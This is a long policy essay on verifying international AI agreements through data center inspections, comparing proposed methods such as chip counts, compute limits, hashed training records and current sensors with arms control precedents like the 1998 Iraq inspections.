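No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW has practised them in exercises, but the timetable and the rules on covering equipment have never been tested on a host with something to hide. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, so inspectors have tried out its provisions for restricted-access sites only in exercises.

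Kerr and Nikitin report that 148 countries had signed an Additional Protocol by October 2017, and IAEA inspectors carry out complementary access every year. But the IAEA publishes little about individual visits, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well Article 7 protects companies or how often it hinders inspectors.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Fear of one may have kept some governments from cheating, but the reasons for this are more likely political. A state that requests an inspection has to accuse another government openly, reveal some of what it knows and risk finding nothing.

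The IAEA has had similar trouble with special inspections, which it can request under its safeguards agreements when ordinary inspections are not enough. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, names only two cases in which the agency has used this right, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that it has in effect forfeited the right. Kelley, who took part in the nuclear inspections in Iraq, writes that the agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which the host can describe as voluntary. He concludes that inspectors who give away rights find them hard to recover. This supports Duelfer's decision to put on record that his concessions at the palaces did not bind later missions.

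### The samples from Parchin

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a large steel chamber. The IAEA asked to visit the building in early 2012, and Iran refused. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and renovating the building.

In July 2015 the IAEA and Iran agreed on a plan to resolve the remaining questions about Iran's past work, with a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so its Article 7 did not govern the visit. That September Iranian technicians took swabs from the building without IAEA inspectors beside them, according to Iran's atomic energy organization. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, said the agency had monitored the process and that the samples were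 authentic. He then toured the building and found it empty.

Critics complained that Iran was inspecting itself. This was partly unfair, because the model safeguards agreement already lets inspectors observe sampling at nuclear plants and obtain duplicates, without necessarily taking the samples themselves. The inspectors' absence from the room was a better reason for concern. Remote monitoring can work if inspectors choose the sampling points and control the swabs and seals, but the arrangement was secret, so outsiders could not check whether it met these conditions.

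The IAEA reported in December 2015 that the samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also found that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives, and that Iran's activities at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined verification. The three years of delay probably harmed verification more than the way Iran took the samples.

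IAEA access in Iran has since become much narrower. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that, as of November 2025, Iran was cooperating only at the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor, after Israeli and American strikes that June and the return of UN sanctions in September. Iran's reported conditions for full cooperation included a guarantee that nobody would attack its nuclear facilities again, much like the guarantee Aziz wanted in 1997 before he would give Butler a map.

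## What an inspection of an AI data center would check and could expose

Treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention let a host cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. That is harder in an AI data center, because the same chips can train a banned model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and they look the same doing either. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were calculating, and those calculations contain the owner's most valuable secrets.

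No international agreement yet provides for inspections of AI data centers, but since 2025 researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could check and how owners could protect their secrets during an inspection.

### What the building contains

An AI data center houses thousands of chips specialized for the arithmetic AI models need, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) also lists ordinary processors, memory, data storage, network equipment and cooling systems among the hardware an owner might have to declare. A fast internal network lets thousands of chips work on one job, and separate links connect the building to the outside world.

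Most of these jobs, or workloads, are either training or inference. In training, the chips adjust the numbers that make up a model, called its weights, often for weeks at a time. In inference, they use a finished model to answer requests. The same building may also run jobs unrelated to AI, such as climate simulations.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the computing that an owner declares from the computing that it might hide. Inspectors would check that declared models were produced as the owner claims and that they meet the rules. They would also have to account for all the chip time at known data centers and look for data centers that nobody had declared. At a single site, this comes down to four questions:

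- Has the owner declared the site?
- How many chips does it hold, and of what type?
- What workloads have the chips run?
- Did any training run pass the agreed limit?

A visit can confirm that a declared site exists, but not that the list of sites is complete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a violator might keep small secret data centers, and that checks on monitored chips cannot reveal what happens in them. To find these sites, inspectors would need other evidence, such as satellite images and records of chip sales and electricity use.

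Counting chips is the most familiar task, because the United States already checks where some exported chips have gone. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how officials or auditors could compare a site's inventory with export records and then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. They also describe how a host could deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for machines already shipped to China, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the stickers for tampering.

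### From a count of chips to a limit on training

Rules on training often set a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A simple formula estimates it:

**training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds**

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40 percent of their capacity on one training run for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. The run takes 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,590,000, or about 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The same chips would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 operations.

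Inspectors can count the chips at a site and use the top speed of that chip type to calculate the most computing the site could have done in a given time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need 116 days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations. If the owner installed them 60 days ago, inspectors can rule out that the site completed a run of that size on its own.

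After 116 days, the chip count is no longer conclusive. It does not show how heavily the chips were used, or whether they were used for one large run or a hundred small ones. The owner could also have divided a run among several data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that developers could do this with little loss of efficiency, so that its proposals would still work if dividing runs became easy.

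An agreement would also have to specify which operations count, because most chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Inspectors need measurements or records from inside the data center to determine the two remaining factors, the share of capacity used and the duration. Governments now mostly rely on what companies tell them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the training compute that companies report.

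### What the owner would want to protect

An owner's secrets could leak in different ways. An inspector walking through a server hall would learn a lot about its locks but almost nothing about the models on its servers.

| Secret | Eyes | Camera | Network connection | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | No | Yes, if someone can copy the files | Only if the log includes saved copies of the model |
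| Training methods | A little, from screens and the layout of the racks | The same, with a lasting record | Yes, if it reaches code or internal traffic | Yes, from code, datasets and the length of runs |
| Customers' data | Only what is on a screen | Only what is on a screen | Yes, if the traffic is readable | Yes, if it includes requests or account names |
| Classified workloads | That a closed area exists | Labels and special equipment | The content, or at least its timing and volume | Who ran what, and when |
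| The facility's defences | Guards, locks and power supplies | The same, in enough detail to help an attacker | Weaknesses in the software | Alarms and records of who entered |

Model weights are the most valuable item, since whoever copies them has the model. They are easy to protect from a visitor who only looks, because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which nobody could memorize or usefully photograph. But that much data fits on a portable drive, so an inspector connecting a device is a greater risk to the owner than anything an inspector sees.

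Training methods are harder to protect, because even a summary can help a competitor. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, extensive access so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right, however, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, so readers could see how much they had to take on trust.

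Companies usually keep the amount of compute they use for a training run secret for competitive reasons, so inspectors might report only whether a run had stayed under the limit.

A complete log of a data center's computing would give inspectors most of the information they need, but it would also reveal most of the owner's secrets. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing in GPU-hours, with the user, the type of chip and the time. The log would also list code and datasets for research jobs and include transcripts for many customer requests. An outside auditor would check the company's figures, and the public would see mainly the share of computing used for each activity. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors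 could limit the error to about 6 percent.

The owner could help protect classified work by choosing the site carefully. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Inspectors would then see less by accident. This is easy to do before a data center is built, but it does not help with a military's own AI data center, where the workloads themselves are secret.

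### Checking the work without seeing it

Several proposals rely on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the file from the hash alone. An owner could give inspectors hashes of its records while a job was running, without handing over the records. If it later altered a record, the record would no longer match its hash.

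Inspectors would then choose some of the records at random, and a secure computer would repeat that part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system, called AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to adapt its private model to their needs. The company divides the model's layers into blocks, records the data that pass from one block to the next, and sends the customer hashes of the data. When the customer asks for a check, the system confirms that the stored data match the hashes. It then repeats the calculation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The customer learns whether the work was genuine without seeing the model.

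AFTUNE could show that a recorded training step was real, but not that the owner had recorded every job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap by proposing a device on every data link between the chips and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner would store the traffic, and inspectors could later demand that the owner send chosen pieces to a secure facility for checking. A passive splitter on the inspectors' line would let the owner see everything they received, so the owner would not have to trust their equipment.

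Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But if only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The device also could not stop a secret job from running. It is meant to stop the results from leaving through the wires, and other people would have to make sure that nobody carried them out on a drive.

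Repeating the work raises two further problems. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors need a way to tell a harmless difference from a false record. The weights and data also have to be sent somewhere for the check. Harack and colleagues suggest a data center that both sides have verified and that can run agreed tests without revealing what it is testing. Each side would have to be convinced that the other had not hidden a flaw in the chips or software. The data center might also hold several countries' most valuable models at once, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

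Inspectors could check how the chips are being used by measuring their electric current, without handling any files. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. A statistical model fitted only to data from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals that contained prohibited training, even when it was disguised. In a continuous test, the model detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

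This result is promising, but the experiment was small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. The method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals before sending anyone to investigate.

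### Which methods exist now

Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing AI hardware, from those governments could use now to those that are only ideas. The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines Ansari's ratings with more recent proposals.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers on site | Number and type of chips | In use for export controls |
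| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip time used by each customer | In use for billing, but covers only each company's own customers |
| Power meters for a whole site | Roughly how much computing took place | In use, but cannot identify AI training without other evidence |
| Current sensors on individual chips | Whether the work resembles what the owner declared | Tested on one chip |
| Hashed training records and repeated calculations | Whether the sampled work was genuine | Research |
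| Network devices that release only hashes | Whether sampled traffic matches the owner's records | Published design |
| A data center verified by both sides | The results of agreed tests | Proposal |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips | How many operations the chips performed | Needs research and development |

Today's chips contain counters that track their operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and a chip's owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort.

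If states needed inspections before new technology was ready, they would have to rely more on people. Baker and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. Whether these methods work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer describing a hidden training run could also reveal the company's training methods, so interviews would need confidentiality rules too.

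The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing. Inspectors or approved devices would then confirm that the chips stayed off. This check would reveal almost no secrets, but the owner would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

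### Continuous monitoring backed by visits

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses past arms control treaties as a guide to combining monitoring with visits. It draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

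They found that parties to two-party treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate and rely first on continuous monitoring. The inspectorate would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that owners volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data looked wrong or a state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

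The percentages offer limited support for this design because they show what governments agreed to, not which arrangements caught violators. A better argument is that an owner could stop a banned training run, which takes weeks, and start a permitted one before inspectors reached the server hall. A monitor that had been running all month would have recorded the change.

The comparison with older monitoring networks has limits. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test in another country, but Harack and colleagues note that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing from outside. Electricity and export data might reveal that a large data center exists. To learn what the center is doing, the inspectorate would need sensors or records from inside, which would require the owner's consent.

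Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to accuse another, which would remove one likely reason states have never requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. But if the trigger were too sensitive, inspectors would spend their time on false alarms, and each needless visit would expose the owner's secrets.

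They acknowledge that inspection rules would need frequent revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also note that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors with the right skills would be attractive recruits for the companies they inspect, which adds to the worry about what they might take with them.

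### When strong models need less computing

Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that dangerous models need an unusually large amount of it. Anthropic cast doubt on this in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on the company's Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan credited rapid improvements in algorithms and said compute had become an insufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

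Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory limit of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead.

A lower limit catches more models but gives inspectors more places to watch. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips needed 289 days to reach 10^26 operations. In the same time, 1,000 chips could reach 10^25, and a data center of that size is much easier to hide. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute.

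Nesov's reply is fair, but it is only temporarily reassuring if algorithms keep improving. Inspectors can still use a compute limit to decide which training runs to examine first, but they can't assume that every smaller run is harmless, so they would also have to test finished models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another possible limit, based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored almost the same on it, while their results on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.

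Inspectors can test a finished model by sending it questions, without receiving a copy of its weights. But they would need some assurance that the owner had connected them to the right model, which would again require hashes or a trusted computer.

### What companies have accepted so far

Leading AI companies have begun to accept outside scrutiny of their safety practices, but not of their chips. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 later agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to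 finish their work.

Anthropic says it plans to go further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing among activities. METR's review shows that outsiders can already see a good deal inside a company, but that the company may decide how much of the evidence they can publish.

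These arrangements are between a company and evaluators it has agreed to admit, and the company can withdraw from a voluntary promise. The deadlines agreed with the White House don't require a company to let anyone count its chips, attach sensors to them or check its training records against hashes, nor do they give another country's inspectors a right to enter.

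## Whether the 1998 arrangement is a good precedent for data centers

A government that wants to inspect AI data centers has to persuade a host to open a guarded place to foreigners who may report badly on it. Iraq agreed to do this in February 1998, so the memorandum is an obvious place to look for a model. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and the argument below is a reconstruction of what a supporter of the precedent could say. It has five premises:

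1. A state opened its most closely guarded places to international inspectors under negotiated rules.
2. The rules left the inspectors able to do their work.
3. Observers and courteous conduct met the host's real concerns.
4. The conditions that led the host to consent could recur.
5. What inspectors must find and what the host must hide are alike in both cases.

Not all five are true, so negotiators would need to make more than a few changes to adapt the memorandum and the Procedures for data centers. Several clauses are still worth copying.

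### 1. A state opened its most guarded places

In December 1997 Aziz said that no arrangement could ever open the compounds to inspectors, but they were inside a little over three months later. This is good evidence that a flat refusal can be a bargaining position.

However, Iraq first gave the buildings what Duelfer later called "a careful spring cleaning". A data center's owner could clean up much faster. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, the owner could move a two-terabyte model out in under three minutes. Inspectors would still learn more than they would from an emptied palace, because the chips are harder to remove and inspectors could count them to work out the site's computing capacity.

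A supporter could reply that states have also opened sites that held current secrets. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that the two countries told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These examples support the premise better than the Iraqi one, since the factories kept working while the inspectors were there.

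### 2. The rules left inspectors able to do their work

The 1998 visits are a weak precedent for data centers because the experts did not search the compounds. A team looking for hidden files would have found it harder to accept the Iraqi refusals that Duelfer mentioned in the report Annan sent to the Council.

The text of the Procedures supports the premise better. It let the inspectors choose the day, the team and the rooms, and most of the trouble came from practices that Iraq added on site. The Procedures are also not a worse precedent for having been negotiated. Kelley, a former nuclear inspector, writes in a 2023 study for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that even inspectors with a mandate for unrestricted access nearly always have to agree on some times and places with the host.

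The Procedures would probably have worked in a real search if Iraq had followed them, but nobody used them for one. Negotiators who copied them for data centers would be relying on a text that had been tested only once, under easy conditions.

### 3. Observers and courtesy met the host's real concerns

The 1998 arrangement is in most respects a poor precedent for data centers. The diplomats who accompanied the inspectors could confirm that they behaved respectfully, but could not keep Iraq's secrets from hostile governments. Respectful behavior would matter even less to a data center's owner than it did to Iraq, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would do the same damage however politely they behaved.

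South Africa dealt with its concerns more directly. In 1993, after secretly building and then dismantling a small nuclear arsenal, it invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with the programme. The two sides agreed in advance that inspectors would not investigate the programme's foreign suppliers, who could be prosecuted under sanctions laws, or ask about the military systems for delivering the weapons. According to SIPRI, these exclusions did not stop the inspectors from resolving the case.

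South Africa wanted to prove that it had disarmed, so it had little reason to abuse the exclusions. A host that wanted to cheat could put the violation inside an excluded category, for example by calling a banned training run military research. A data center agreement that allowed exclusions would therefore need other evidence about the closed areas, such as a measurement of how much computing was done there.

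The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA was to verify reductions in the two countries' nuclear material without learning how their weapons worked. Engineers built "information barriers", machines that would measure an object and show the inspectors only the conclusion. SIPRI reports that the two countries might have accepted some loopholes between themselves, but thought the risk of designs leaking to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons was too great. The participants declared the project a success, but nobody ever put it into practice. An AI inspectorate that recruited from many countries could meet the same resistance, even with good equipment.

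Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, question whether hosts need so much protection. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. This would expose many trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that a determined government can already steal them. They may be right about research ideas, which employees carry from one company to another. The argument is weaker for classified military work, and it does not cover rival companies, which could benefit from leaked secrets they could never have stolen themselves.

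### 4. The conditions that produced consent could recur

Iraq agreed to the memorandum as a defeated state under sanctions, with American forces gathered in the Gulf. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq* judged that the agreement "almost certainly averted military strikes". According to The Conversation, UNSCOM had already found that it had to invoke the threat of renewed military action to make Iraq comply.

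Nobody can put the United States or China in Iraq's position. Each can veto any Security Council resolution that would impose inspections on it, and each has nuclear weapons. Sanctions on either would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Choussat and Khoja suggest that each could still slow the other down with export controls or sabotage, but sabotage is more likely to make a government keep inspectors out of its data centers than let them in.

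The Iraqi government controlled the presidential compounds, and its officials could have a steel door broken down on the spot. A data center may have several private owners, with one company owning the building, another the chips and a third the model, and none of them can sign a treaty. The host government would have to bind them through legislation or licences, and their customers' contracts might need to change too. But a government can fine a company or withdraw its licence, which is a far milder threat than the one Iraq faced and probably a more dependable one.

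**A smaller state that hosts data centers** is the case closest to 1998. It has no veto in the Security Council, and it may depend on foreign suppliers for every chip. The suppliers' governments could make inspection a condition of sale, which would give the host a reason to consent without a threat of war. But the data center may well belong to an American or Chinese company, whose government could protect it in the Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron.

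States that join a treaty voluntarily let others inspect their sites in exchange for the right to inspect theirs. The INF Treaty worked this way, and so would the coalition led by the United States and China in the draft agreement set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Baker found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures, and that all of them grew out of weaker ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly if they later find the political will.

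Choussat and Khoja think a shock such as mass unemployment or an AI-assisted attack could suddenly produce that political will. So far there is only a little of it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing presented a new dialogue on AI safety as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between the US and Chinese presidents, while Washington had issued no matching statement. The opportunity may also be brief. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy attributes the Chemical Weapons Convention's strong inspection rules to the unusual period after the Soviet collapse, and says governments probably could not have agreed on them later.

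The premise therefore doesn't hold for the two countries that matter most, though it is plausible for some smaller ones. Where consent is voluntary, the memorandum is the wrong starting point, because a host that is free to refuse will ask for reciprocal visits and firm protection for its secrets, and Iraq got neither.

### 5. What must be found and what must be hidden are alike

Data centers resemble the presidential sites in that the evidence is mostly information, which a host can move or destroy quickly, and the host has reason to fear what a rival would do with it. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the "transparency-security tradeoff", because the openness that shows a state is complying can also make it less secure.

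The presidential sites are less like data centers than they first seem. Inspectors in Iraq could in principle look for anthrax and ignore Saddam's travel plans, because the plans were not evidence about anthrax. At a data center, the evidence that a training run took place includes the code, data and weights that the owner wants to protect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical weapons inspectors check whether a substance is present.

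Declared data centers are in one respect easier to verify than Iraq's disarmament was. Iraq had to prove that it had kept nothing anywhere in the country, and UNMOVIC concluded that proving a negative is "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". A declared data center has a known number of chips, and so a known amount of chip time each month. If the owner can account for nearly all of that time, inspectors can rule out a large secret run at the site. They would still have to look for undeclared data centers, and a country would again have to prove a negative to show that it had none.

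### UNSCOM as a model for later inspections

Former inspectors disagree more about how far UNSCOM could be repeated than about how well it worked. Ekéus, its first chairman, calls it a "remarkable success" in SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*. He writes that by 1997 the inspectors had identified and destroyed everything the Security Council had banned, and he wants the Council to set up a permanent verification body staffed as UNSCOM was.

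Ekéus is defending his own record and gives the inspectors too much credit, because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons itself in 1991. But the Iraq Survey Group's findings support his main point that the weapons were gone. He attributes the success to constant support from a united Council, which the inspectors no longer had when Annan went to Baghdad.

An article published by the Arms Control Association recommended passing UNMOVIC's staff and methods to a permanent UN body. At the time, UNMOVIC had 383 trained experts on its roster, arrangements with 11 laboratories, and a budget of about $12 million a year. A similar proposal in Disarmament Diplomacy argued that the existence of such a body would alone deter some governments from seeking banned weapons. An AI inspectorate would also need a standing group of experts, because a team assembled after a crisis begins will arrive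 late.

UNMOVIC's staff were more cautious. In the chapter of lessons that UNMOVIC presents as the inspectors' own views, they doubted that later inspectors would get such sweeping powers, and they preferred inspections that begin in a cooperative atmosphere to inspections under threat of attack.

Duelfer is more pessimistic about repeating the experience. In *Canaries in the cooling tower* he wrote that the world would never again be able to cajole a country as far as it had cajoled Iraq. In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* he calls UNSCOM's work coercive disarmament rather than arms control and says it is "not a perfect model". He finds it hard to imagine the Council running such a system again. But he also thinks inspections can yield information and deter weapons programmes, provided nobody treats them as a substitute for a political settlement.

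Sellström's *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* draws on his work as a UN inspector in both countries and lists distrust among non-Western states as one of the main challenges for the future. That matters for AI because China would be part of the negotiations, and UNSCOM's entanglement with American intelligence is well known. China would be less likely to consent to inspections that relied, as UNSCOM's did, on experts lent by governments.

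Researchers who study verification for AI have mostly used other precedents. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the organizations for chemical weapons and the test ban, and Baker draws his lessons from nuclear treaties. That choice seems right for the institution as a whole, because no favorable view of UNSCOM is based on the special rules for the palaces, and the people who praise it most are praising the years before those rules existed.

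### The Procedures at an imagined data center

Suppose that a treaty forbids any training run above 10^26 operations, and that a state agrees to open one data center under the 1998 Procedures. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

- The site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second.
- The owner puts all of them on one training run and uses 40 percent of their capacity.
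- The run begins on the day of signing, and the inspectors keep to the timetable of 1998.

The table applies the working paragraphs of the Procedures that Annan issued to this site.

| Paragraphs | What they provide | Effect at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | The inspectorate picks the experts and the head of the team; at least two diplomats go along | Chip and security engineers could take part, but the diplomats would be two more people near the owner's secrets |
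| 10 | The head may split the team | Inspectors could enter the server halls, the control room and the network room at the same time |
| 11, 19 and 20 | Diplomats watch for good faith and report | They could report rudeness but would probably not notice someone copying a file |
| 12 and 16 | The inspectors' functions and rights come from existing procedures and Council resolutions | Nothing comparable exists for data centers, so the inspectors would have no powers |
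| 13–15 | The inspectorate decides on the need, the time and the notice | A team could arrive unannounced, but the operator could switch to a permitted job within minutes |
| 17 | The team considers the host's comments and then decides | The owner could explain that a hall holds classified work, and the team could enter anyway without protecting it |
| 18 | The Commissioner's report goes to the Security Council | Fifteen governments could read whatever the report contained |
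| 21 | The rules may be revised in the light of experience | This would be useful for a fast-moving technology, but the paragraph does not say who may revise them |

Paragraphs 12 and 16 show how much the Procedures depended on the underlying resolutions. A negotiator who copied only the Procedures would have rules for entering sites but no right to inspect them.

The timetable is a bigger problem. At the assumed rate the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations every second.

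| Days after signing | What happened in 1998 | Operations since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Annan issued the Procedures | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 26 | The experts met in Bahrain | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 30 | Iraq received formal notice | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| 31 | Inspectors entered the first compound | 1.07 × 10^26 |
| 37 | They reached the Republican Palace | 1.28 × 10^26 |

The run would pass the limit on day 29, before the host had received formal notice. On day 31 the inspectors would find 100,000 chips being used to answer customers' questions. A site with 10,000 chips would have performed only about 1.07 × 10^25 operations by then, which is below the limit. The later gap in the inspections, from the end of the visits on 2 April 1998 to Iraq's break with the inspectors on 5 August, was longer. In that time the larger site could have performed about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for four runs above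 the limit.

Even an unannounced visit would not solve this, because the inspectors need evidence about the days before.

Tamper-evident records, which reveal whether anyone has altered them, could supply it. Suppose the owner makes one record for each chip every hour and immediately sends the inspectors a hash of it. In 31 days, the site's 100,000 chips would produce 74.4 million records. A run of 10^26 operations would take up about 93 percent of the chip time in that period at 40 percent of capacity, and 37 percent even if the chips somehow ran at full capacity.

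An owner hiding the run would therefore have to falsify at least 37 percent of the records. If inspectors checked ten records at random, and each check reliably exposed a false one, they would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Random checks would have been much less effective at the palaces. If Iraq had hidden a file in one of the roughly 1,000 buildings, inspectors who searched ten at random would have had a 1 percent chance of choosing the right building.

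The owner could also delete the records, much as Iraq destroyed weapons without supervision. The treaty could treat any missing chip time as training at full speed. If 1 percent of the month's records were missing, the hidden training could total at most 2.7 × 10^24 operations, far below the limit, and inspectors could reasonably overlook the gap. If half were missing, inspectors could not rule out a violation, and the owner would have to account for the gap.

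Records alone would not stop the run, and by the time inspectors discovered it, the owner might have a finished model and several copies. But inspectors who checked the records every week would have a good chance of catching the run at about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the limit. Recording also has to begin before the treaty takes effect, and the equipment should be installed and tested before any limit applies. This would reverse the order of 1998, when Annan and Aziz agreed to open the compounds first and left the working rules for later.

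### Which provisions to keep, change or drop

| Provision in 1998 | Verdict | Version for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors choose the time | Keep | Visits without notice, backed by continuous records |
| Fixed perimeters | Keep and extend | A surveyed boundary, plus a list of chips, power supplies and network links |
| Senior diplomats as observers | Change | A few observers with technical skill, who cannot delay entry |
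| Respect for "legitimate concerns" | Drop | An explicit list of protected information |
| No rule on data | Add one | Inspectors take only what they need, under joint seal |
| Appeals to the Secretary-General | Drop | A named technical panel with a deadline |
| "Initial and subsequent entries" | Change | A stated number of years, with no limit on visits |

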